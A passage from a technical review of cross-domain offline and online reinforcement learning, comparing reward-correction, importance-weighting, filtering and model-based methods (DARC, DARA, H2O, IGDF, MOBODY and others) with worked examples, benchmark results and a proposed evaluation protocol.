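
½ · E_target[ (Bellman error)² ] + ½ · E_source[ w · (Bellman error)² ]

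For action A, both halves of this loss are minimised at a value of 5. Without the weights, the source half would be minimised at 9 and the whole loss at 7, which is high enough to make the learner prefer A to B.

H2O also uses the logarithm. It averages log(p_source / p_target) for each simulated state and action. It then lowers value estimates most where this average is largest, and raises them on the target data. The method adapts CQL, an offline algorithm that keeps value estimates low for actions outside its dataset.

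Niu and colleagues tested H2O on Half-Cheetah with doubled gravity, reduced friction or noisy joints in the simulator, using target data of three quality levels. They say that H2O did best in almost all tasks, but in their table, which averages each result over five seeds, it leads in six of nine. DARC leads in the other three, which are the tasks with medium-expert data, although two of those leads are far smaller than the spread between seeds. In the third, with reduced friction, DARC scored 9038 and H2O 6745.

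Their ablation, on one task with doubled gravity, separates the weights from the penalty:

| Version | Average return in the target |
|---|---|
| Full H2O | 6813 |
| No penalty on value estimates | 6501 |
| No weights | 4721 |
| Neither | 5290 |
| CQL on target data only | 5774 |
| Ordinary training in the simulator only | 4513 |

Removing the weights lowered the score by about 2,100 points, and removing the penalty lowered it by about 300. Without the weights, the simulated data hurt performance, since CQL scored higher with no simulator. However, the simulator is deterministic, so changing gravity makes the true likelihood ratio zero or undefined. The estimated weights probably worked more as a smooth measure of similarity than as the likelihood ratio in the formula.

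Niu and colleagues also trained a two-wheeled balancing robot using 100,000 transitions recorded under human control. H2O kept the robot upright and close to its target speed. With CQL, the robot hit the ground in the standing task and drove at nearly twice the target speed in the other. With DARC, it failed almost immediately in both.

H2O performed worse than a simpler baseline in a later comparison by Kong and colleagues. *H2O+* (2023) also criticizes it as too conservative and calls its explicit estimate of the dynamics gap resource-intensive and prone to error.

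### Filtering as all-or-nothing weighting

A filter keeps some source transitions and discards the rest, which amounts to giving each a weight of 1 or 0. No single transition can dominate the loss, and the scores only need to rank transitions correctly. IGDF, from *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learns its score by contrasting target transitions with many mismatched ones. The score measures how well a next state fits the target's dynamics, given the state and action. It serves the same purpose as a transition ratio but does not need to equal that ratio, because IGDF uses it to select transitions.

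With a tenth of the usual target data, IGDF had the highest total score over 18 tasks with changed body masses or noisy joints. It came within 12% of the best results that other methods obtained from the full target data.

Filtering does not restore target values when outcomes are random. Suppose a filter ranks the source tries of A by the true ratio and so keeps slips first. A then appears to be worth 0 if the filter keeps a tenth of the tries, 5 if it keeps a fifth, and 8 if it keeps half. The correct value is 5, which the filter produces only if it happens to keep a fifth. The problem is smaller in nearly deterministic worlds, where an outcome either fits the target or does not.

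A filter can also select accurate but useless data. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, gave IGDF a mixture of two datasets for the one-legged Hopper. One half came from a random policy with the target's own dynamics, the other from an expert on a robot with a larger head. IGDF kept only random-policy data and scored 39. Their method, DVDF, ranks transitions by

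λ · (dynamics score) + (1 − λ) · (advantage in the source)

and scored 67. The setting λ has to trade off dynamics against reward, much as the correction coefficient does. The advantage also describes the wrong world. In the source, A is worth 3 more than B, so this term would favour samples of A.

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out a further problem with mixing several source worlds in *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*. An advantage function trained on the whole mixture can undervalue the best available behaviour in a difficult world because it compares that behaviour with results from easier ones. Their method, V2A, first infers which dynamics produced each trajectory and then learns advantages separately for each. On a Half-Cheetah mixture, V2A scored 63 and DVDF scored 46. The researchers built this mixture and the Hopper one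 as motivating examples to expose DVDF's weakness, so the gaps probably overstate the usual benefit.

### Ratios of occupancies

Some imitation methods use weights that look similar but compare how often two datasets or policies visit a state and action. Xie and colleagues use such an occupancy ratio to select demonstrations, keeping everything above a threshold. They acknowledge that this is biased, but preferred it because resampling in proportion to the weights could have higher variance. On real-robot tasks, their selection rule raised success rates by 30% on average over an earlier retrieval method.

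AdaptDICE, from Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, mixes two occupancy ratios:

w(s, a) = β · w_source + (1 − β) · w_target

In each world, the ratio divides the occupancy of the policy to imitate by that of the whole dataset, which also includes imperfect behaviour. Learned functions translate target states and actions into source ones, so the two worlds can even have different state and action spaces. Training moves β towards whichever ratio currently has the smaller estimated error. The policy then learns by weighted behaviour cloning. (The paper's background section omits the minus sign from the cloning loss. Minimizing the printed version would teach the policy to avoid the actions with the largest weights.)

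Unlike transition ratios, occupancy ratios can change which action weighted cloning favors. Suppose the target dataset contains A and B equally often, and a target expert picks A 27% of the time. The target ratios are 0.54 for A and 1.46 for B, so weighted cloning picks A 27% of the time. A source expert who picks A 95% of the time gives ratios of 1.9 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, which weights the two sets of ratios equally, the cloned policy picks A 61% of the time. The source ratios help when the two experts agree, but they push the policy toward the wrong action if the change in dynamics should change the expert's choice.

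Unlike DYNAIL, AdaptDICE therefore needs some demonstrations from the target. Chu and colleagues report that AdaptDICE outperformed their baselines on simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks using only one expert trajectory and imperfect target data.

### Choosing between the logarithm and the ratio

In most cases, the purpose should determine whether to weight by the transition ratio or add its logarithm to the reward. Weighting source transitions by the ratio estimates what actions are worth in the target under a given reward. Adding the logarithm is suited to keeping a policy to actions that work similarly in the source and target, or to reproducing a demonstrator's runs. A reward learned from demonstrations should first be fitted without weights, using the demonstrator's dynamics. The choice between the two methods should come only when training the policy.

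Overlap determines whether the weights are usable. The effective sample size is best computed separately for each action or region of states, because an overall average can hide a low value in one of them. With about 100 effective samples, the error of an average is roughly a tenth of the standard deviation. With far fewer, it helps to compare results under several truncation caps. If the preferred action changes with the cap, the logarithm is safer, because clipping limits how far any one transition can move the reward. The exception is an action like E, which has some source outcomes that are impossible in the target. The weights for such an action stay small, but the logarithm wrongly forbids it. If an action's average weight is far below 1, the source lacks outcomes that matter, and only more target data will help.

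Weighting whole runs is impractical over a long horizon because the weights multiply at each step, but single transitions can still be weighted. If the effective number of runs shrinks by a factor of 2.78 per step, 1,000 runs count as about 130 after two steps and 17 after four. A method that learns values one transition at a time avoids this multiplication. A method that has to score complete runs should add the logarithms of the weights instead. Over ten tries of A, the sum of the logarithms has a standard deviation of about 2, compared with about 165 for the product of the weights.

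## Recognising failure and judging the result

A bad correction rarely stops training, and the fault appears only in how the resulting policy behaves or scores. Most symptoms have several possible causes, which call for different responses.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner stands still | Every movement costs more than it earns | Score a motionless run and a competent run on the corrected reward | Lower the coefficient or the clipping limit |
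| The learner avoids the changed region | The change is harmful, or it is useful and the correction penalises it | Look for valuable target transitions that carry a large penalty | If the change is useful, weight by the ratio or learn values from target data |
| The correction swamps the reward | Saturated classifiers, or a reward in small units | Compare how much each varies between actions | Fix the classifiers and units before changing the coefficient |
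| The correction vanishes | The policy already avoids the change, or the classifiers learned nothing | Score transitions known to differ | Retrain the classifiers only if these also score near zero |
| Returns are good in practice and poor in the target | The correction does not estimate target return | Run the policy in the target | Select policies by target return |
| Results swing with the coefficient | The choice of action flips at a threshold, or the runs are noisy | Repeat the sweep with new seeds | Prefer a wide range of good values to a single peak |

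### A learner that stands still

Standing still usually works the same way in both worlds, so its correction is near zero. In a nearly deterministic simulator, every movement may get the full penalty. Suppose walking earns 1 per step and the correction is clipped at 5. With a coefficient of 1, walking scores −4 per step and standing scores 0, so the learner stands still.

Before training, the user can compute the corrected reward for two recorded runs, one motionless and one walking competently, to check which scores higher. In this case walking scores higher only if the coefficient is below 0.2. A coefficient that small may also be too weak to discourage the movements that really are dangerous, in which case the classifiers need fixing first.

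### When the best route lies where the dynamics changed

*Over-avoidance* is harder to fix because it can occur even when the ratio is exactly right. Suppose two routes lead to a goal. The long route earns 4 in both the source and the target. The shortcut goes through a door and earns 8 if the door opens and 0 if it jams. The door opens on 2% of pushes in the source and 95% in the target. The shortcut earns 0.16 on average in the source and 7.6 in the target, so the learner should take it there.

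A learner that practises in the source gets a correction of +3.86 when the door opens and −2.98 when it jams, which averages −2.84. For a learner that practises in the target and matches the source, the signs reverse and the average is −3.52. DARA's offline setting is a third case. Here it has 1,000 recorded pushes from the source and 20 from the target, and the door opens in each set at exactly the rate for that environment.

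| Learner | Score for the shortcut | Choice (the long way scores 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Practises in source, no correction | 0.16 | Long way |
| Practises in source, corrected | −2.68 | Long way |
| Practises in target, no correction | 7.60 | Shortcut |
| Practises in target, coefficient 1 | 4.08 | Shortcut, barely |
| Practises in target, coefficient 2 | 0.56 | Long way |
| Pooled data, no correction | 0.31 | Long way |
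| Pooled data, DARA's correction | −2.48 | Long way |
| The 20 target pushes alone | 7.60 | Shortcut |
| Source pushes weighted by the ratio | 7.60 | Shortcut |

The learner that practises in the source gets this wrong with or without the correction, since it hardly ever sees the door open. The learner in the target goes through the door regularly, but a coefficient above about 1.02 is enough to send it back to the long way. In the offline case, the 20 target pushes would have settled the question on their own, but pooling them with the source data obscures that evidence, and the correction obscures it further.

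Weighting by the ratio gives the right value, but 1,000 weighted source pushes carry about as much information as 22 target pushes. If the door never opened in the source, weighting would fail too.

In *MOBODY*, Guo and colleagues make this objection against both reward correction and data filtering. They argue that such methods train the policy mostly on regions where the two worlds agree, so it never explores high-reward target states that lie elsewhere. Their alternative is to practise in a learned model of the target. The policy starts from recorded states, the model predicts what its actions would do in the target, and a penalty lowers the predicted reward where the model is uncertain. The policy also learns to stay near recorded actions, most strongly where the estimated target value is high. (As printed, that weight uses the value of the policy's own action, so it can't separate good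 recorded actions from bad ones in the same state.)

The gains were largest under large shifts. With friction at five times its normal value, MOBODY scored 31.2 on the four-legged Ant and DARA scored 7.8, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. But on the one-legged Hopper, both scored about 8.

The dynamics model doesn't account for all of this. MOBODY's scores on eight Walker2d tasks total 406. The total fell to 272 when the dynamics model was trained on target data alone, and to 263 when an ordinary imitation term replaced the weighted one. If nobody has pushed the door in the target, a learned model can only predict from source data whether it opens. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* generates whole trajectories instead, because small one-step errors accumulate over long model runs.

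### A correction that swamps the reward or vanishes

The size of the correction matters less than how much it differs between actions. When episodes have a fixed length, subtracting the same amount from every action's reward doesn't change which policy is best. In the running example, the difference in correction between the risky push A and the safe detour B is only about an eighth of the difference in reward. If the difference in correction were 10 or 100 times the difference in reward on a real task, the learner would effectively ignore the reward.

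A correction near zero can mean success, but it can also mean that the classifiers have failed. On DARC's broken robot arm, the correction rose to about zero because the policy stopped relying on the faulty joint. To check the classifiers, the user can give them transitions that the policy now avoids, such as strong commands to that joint. If these transitions receive a large penalty, the classifiers work. If they also score near zero, the usual causes are too much input noise and batches with hardly any transitions from the domain with less data.

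### Good returns in practice, poor returns in the target

DARAIL's experiments showed that DARC can lose much of its score when moved to the target. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides a wider test with a shared benchmark, built because papers in this field mostly used their own tasks. The source and target worlds can each be online, where the learner can act, or offline, with only recorded data, which gives four settings.

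| Tasks | Number | What changes in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Four walking and running robots | 80 | Friction, gravity, the range of a joint, or the size of a body part |
| Ant in a maze | 18 | The layout of the walls |
| Robot hand | 24 | The range of finger joints, or the size of the fingers |

The benchmark multiplies friction and gravity by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5, and grades changes to the robots' bodies as easy, medium or hard. For the fully online setting, Lyu and colleagues chose 24 tasks and gave each method a million source steps and 100,000 target steps, with five seeds. They judged every method by its score in the target.

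No method did best on all the shifts. PAR, which penalises source data by a learned measure of mismatch, did best on the walking robots but failed on the mazes and the hand. Only DARC and a version of soft actor-critic did comparatively well on the hand. That version uses importance weights from the same kind of classifiers as DARC, and it often did worse than DARC. The recorded hand data also support DARC, since Lyu and colleagues used DARC to collect them after ordinary training in the target had achieved nothing in five million steps.

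No method achieved a meaningful score in the mazes. This is discouraging for a technique often explained using the example of a longer wall, although these mazes give a reward only at the goal and would be hard to learn anyway. On many other shifts, soft actor-critic did well when trained on data from both the source and target environments with no correction. This baseline needs rewards from the target, which DARC as published does not.

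On Ant with half the normal friction, DARC learned a fairly good policy in the source but struggled in the target. VGDF, which filters data using value estimates, did the reverse. Choosing between them by source return would have selected DARC, which was worse in the target. Lyu and colleagues conclude that source performance is not a reliable guide to target performance. Their comparison covered only two tasks, but one clear reversal is enough to show that source return is not a safe way to choose a policy.

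### Results that swing with the coefficient

A small change in the coefficient can produce a large change in return, because the policy changes only when one action's corrected score overtakes another's. Suppose the running example also has an action F, which earns 10 on success and succeeds 70% of the time in the source and 90% in the target. F is then worth 9 in the target and is the best choice there.

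In source practice, A scores 9 − 0.368η, F scores 7 − 0.154η and B scores 6. The learner picks A until η reaches about 8.2, then switches to B, so its target return jumps from 5 to 6 and stays there. It never picks F, because F has fallen below B by η = 6.5. A sweep over η would show a sudden improvement and then a flat line. Only a comparison with a learner trained in the target could show that a return of 9 was possible.

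When there are many states, each has its own thresholds, and classifier noise shifts all of them from seed to seed. A single high point in a sweep is therefore weak evidence. Good results at several neighbouring values are more convincing.

### DARA as a baseline in later comparisons

ODRL also includes DARA, for the case in which both worlds offer only recorded data. Later papers use this setting to compare DARA with new methods, usually with a million source transitions and 5,000 from the target. Besides *MOBODY* and the work of Xia and colleagues, they include Yan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction*, and Liu and Long (2026), in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Dividing their total scores by the number of tasks gives these averages:

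| Comparison | Tasks | DARA | IQL on pooled data, no correction | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 32, gravity and friction | 27.8 | 28.2 | 44.6 |
| Xia and colleagues | 32, gravity and friction | 27.7 | 28.0 | 37.7 |
| Yan and colleagues | 24, gravity and body shape | 28.0 | 28.2 | 43.6 |
| Liu and Long | 12, walking robots | 24.8 | 27.2 | 48.7 |
| Liu and Long | 8, robot hand | 31.5 | 37.6 | 56.7 |

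DARA does no better on average than IQL, an offline algorithm that ignores the difference in dynamics. This is much worse than in DARA's original tests, where the correction nearly always raised the mean score.

It also complicates the over-avoidance objection. If the penalty were the main reason for DARA's low scores, removing it should raise them a great deal. IQL is roughly DARA without the penalty, yet the two score nearly the same on the walking robots. The door example suggests why, since pooling the data was enough to hide the shortcut. The new methods' advantage probably comes as much from better use of the target data as from dropping the penalty.

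Yan and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that 5,000 target transitions are too few to train reliable classifiers. Summed over four tasks, DARA scores 98.5 and IQL 86.7 with 5,000 target transitions. With 100,000, DARA scores 145.5 and IQL 148.1. The extra data helped both methods and removed DARA's small lead, although scores vary so much between seeds that neither gap means much.

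The table also contains less independent evidence than it appears to. The friction scores for IQL, DARA and MOBODY in Liu and Long's comparison match, after rounding, those Guo and colleagues report at five times normal friction. Many of Xia and colleagues' scores for IQL and DARA also match Guo and colleagues', but with the two labels swapped, so one of the tables must have them the wrong way round. The two methods' totals are so close that the swap hardly affects them, but it makes the gap between DARA and IQL on any single task unreliable.

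All these papers introduce a rival method, so their writers had an incentive to tune it carefully. Even ODRL isn't fully neutral, since some of its creators also developed PAR and VGDF. An independent group that tuned DARA's coefficient separately for each shift might get better results, but probably not enough to close a gap of 10 to 25 points.

All of these experiments use a given reward, so they don't show how the correction behaves with a learned one. Demonstrations from the source contain no successful trips through a door that was always jammed there, so the learned reward beyond it is a guess. Over-avoidance would keep the learner away from states where its reward is unreliable, which might help. But the learned reward might already undervalue the new route, and the correction would make that worse. ODRL does not include DYNAIL or ODIRL, the two methods built for this case.

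### Repairs and what they change

The proposed repairs mostly keep the source data but change which parts of it the learner trusts.

Daoudi and colleagues' conservative penalty keeps a policy near a few recorded target runs, which may suit worlds that differ slightly at every step. The learner would still not find the door, because it practises in the world where the door jams.

**Correcting individual transitions.** Yan and colleagues keep the source's states and change the actions. From the target data, they train an inverse model that predicts which action leads from one state to the next. If gravity is stronger in the target and a robot needs more force to make the same hop, the model replaces the recorded action with a stronger one. A second model adjusts the reward. A third model predicts the next state in the target, and the method keeps the new action only if the prediction error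 with it is less than λ times the error with the old action.

Correcting every transition without that last test hurt performance in some environments. Yan and colleagues set λ to 1 or 5, and at 5 the new action's error can be almost five times the original's, although they describe the test as requiring a substantially smaller error. The method also depends on nearly deterministic dynamics. For the risky push A, the inverse model would correctly infer that a push caused each outcome, so the method would change nothing. Nine in ten recorded pushes would still succeed, and A would still appear to be worth 9.

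**Estimating the mismatch locally.** Xia and colleagues estimate the mismatch separately for each group of similar transitions. They never discard a whole group, which should limit over-avoidance. They keep 90% of the source transitions in the groups with the least mismatch and 70% in those with the most, and stricter filtering did worse. They also tested a case built to suit the method, adding different amounts of noise to different regions of the source data, and their total score was 29% above that of the best rival. On Hopper, using 30 or 50 groups worked better than using 10 or 100.

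**Comparing values instead of transitions.** Liu and Long object that similar transitions can lead to very different returns. A Hopper with a heavier upper body can lift its leg exactly as before and fall over two steps later. The dynamics must differ somewhere along the way for this to happen, but a method that scores each transition separately will still trust the leg lift. Their weight for a source transition is proportional to

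exp( − | (r + γV(s′)) − (r̂ + γV(ŝ′)) | )

where r and s′ are the recorded reward and next state, r̂ and ŝ′ are what a model predicts for the same action in the target, and V is a value function trained only on target data. The difference is measured in reward, not nats, so a mismatch that costs nothing carries no penalty.

This handles the door well. If the model correctly predicts a value of 7.6 for pushing it, a jam in the source data gets a weight of about 0.0005 and an opening gets 0.67. Combined with the 20 target pushes, and ignoring the scaling of weights within a batch, this gives the shortcut a value of 7.65. The correction for action A is cruder. The model predicts the average value of 5, so successes and slips are equally far from the prediction and the weighted source data still average 9. But each gets a weight of only 0.007, so the 100 target tries dominate and the method correctly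 puts A at 5.2, below the detour's 6, by largely ignoring the source data. Both results depend on the target model and V, which have to learn from very little target data.

Liu and Long checked their weights by replaying 10,000 source actions in the target environment and measuring the true difference in value. On both tasks they tried, a larger estimated difference went with a larger true one. This did not hold for a transition-similarity score from an earlier filtering method. They did not run the same check on the log-ratio. They also found that source data should be used only for the value estimates. Letting the policy learn from source actions as well cut the score on one Hopper task from 64.6 to 23.4.

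**Declining to transfer.** If the shift is too large, it may be best to leave out the source data. In the shortcut example, 20 target pushes alone gave the right answer, and adding 1,000 source pushes made it wrong. A deployed robot can likewise stop or ask for help in states unlike any in the target data. It will complete fewer tasks as a result, so a fair report gives both how often the robot stops and how well it does when it continues.

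### A test protocol

The following tests would show whether the correction is worth using on a particular task.

1. **Measure the true task in the target.** Neither the source return nor the corrected reward will do. If the reward is learned, score the policy on something outside it, such as the share of runs that reach the goal.

2. **Train the same learner without the correction.** Keep the data, the network and the training time the same and set the coefficient to zero. For DYNAIL, also train a single discriminator on state, action and next state.

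3. **Train on the target data alone.** Give this learner every target transition that the corrected one used, including those spent on the classifiers and on choosing the coefficient. If it does as well, the source data have added nothing.

4. **Sweep the coefficient.** Values of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 cover a useful range, and −1 is a cheap control for the sign. Report the whole curve. If the six non-negative settings were really equal and each mean had a standard error of 2.2 points, the best would still look about 2.8 points better than the average. The chosen value therefore needs fresh runs.

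5. **Use enough seeds.** Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three seeds per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 4.1 points, and with five it is 3.2. A true difference of 5 points needs about eight seeds to reach two standard errors. Different seeds should also use different demonstrations or recorded data where possible, because otherwise the spread leaves out the luck of the dataset.

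6. **Grade the shift, in both directions.** Start with no shift, where the correction should make no difference. Then include changes that make the source's best behaviour worse and changes that open up something better, since only the second kind exposes over-avoidance. The nominal size of a shift is a poor guide to its difficulty. Lyu and colleagues cut the range of Ant's ankle joints from 40 degrees to 8, their hardest level, and almost every method still did well.

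7. **Repeat the test with the true reward where one exists.** If the correction helps with the true reward and fails with the learned one, the learned reward is the place to look. If it fails with both, the fault lies in the ratio or in how the learner uses it.
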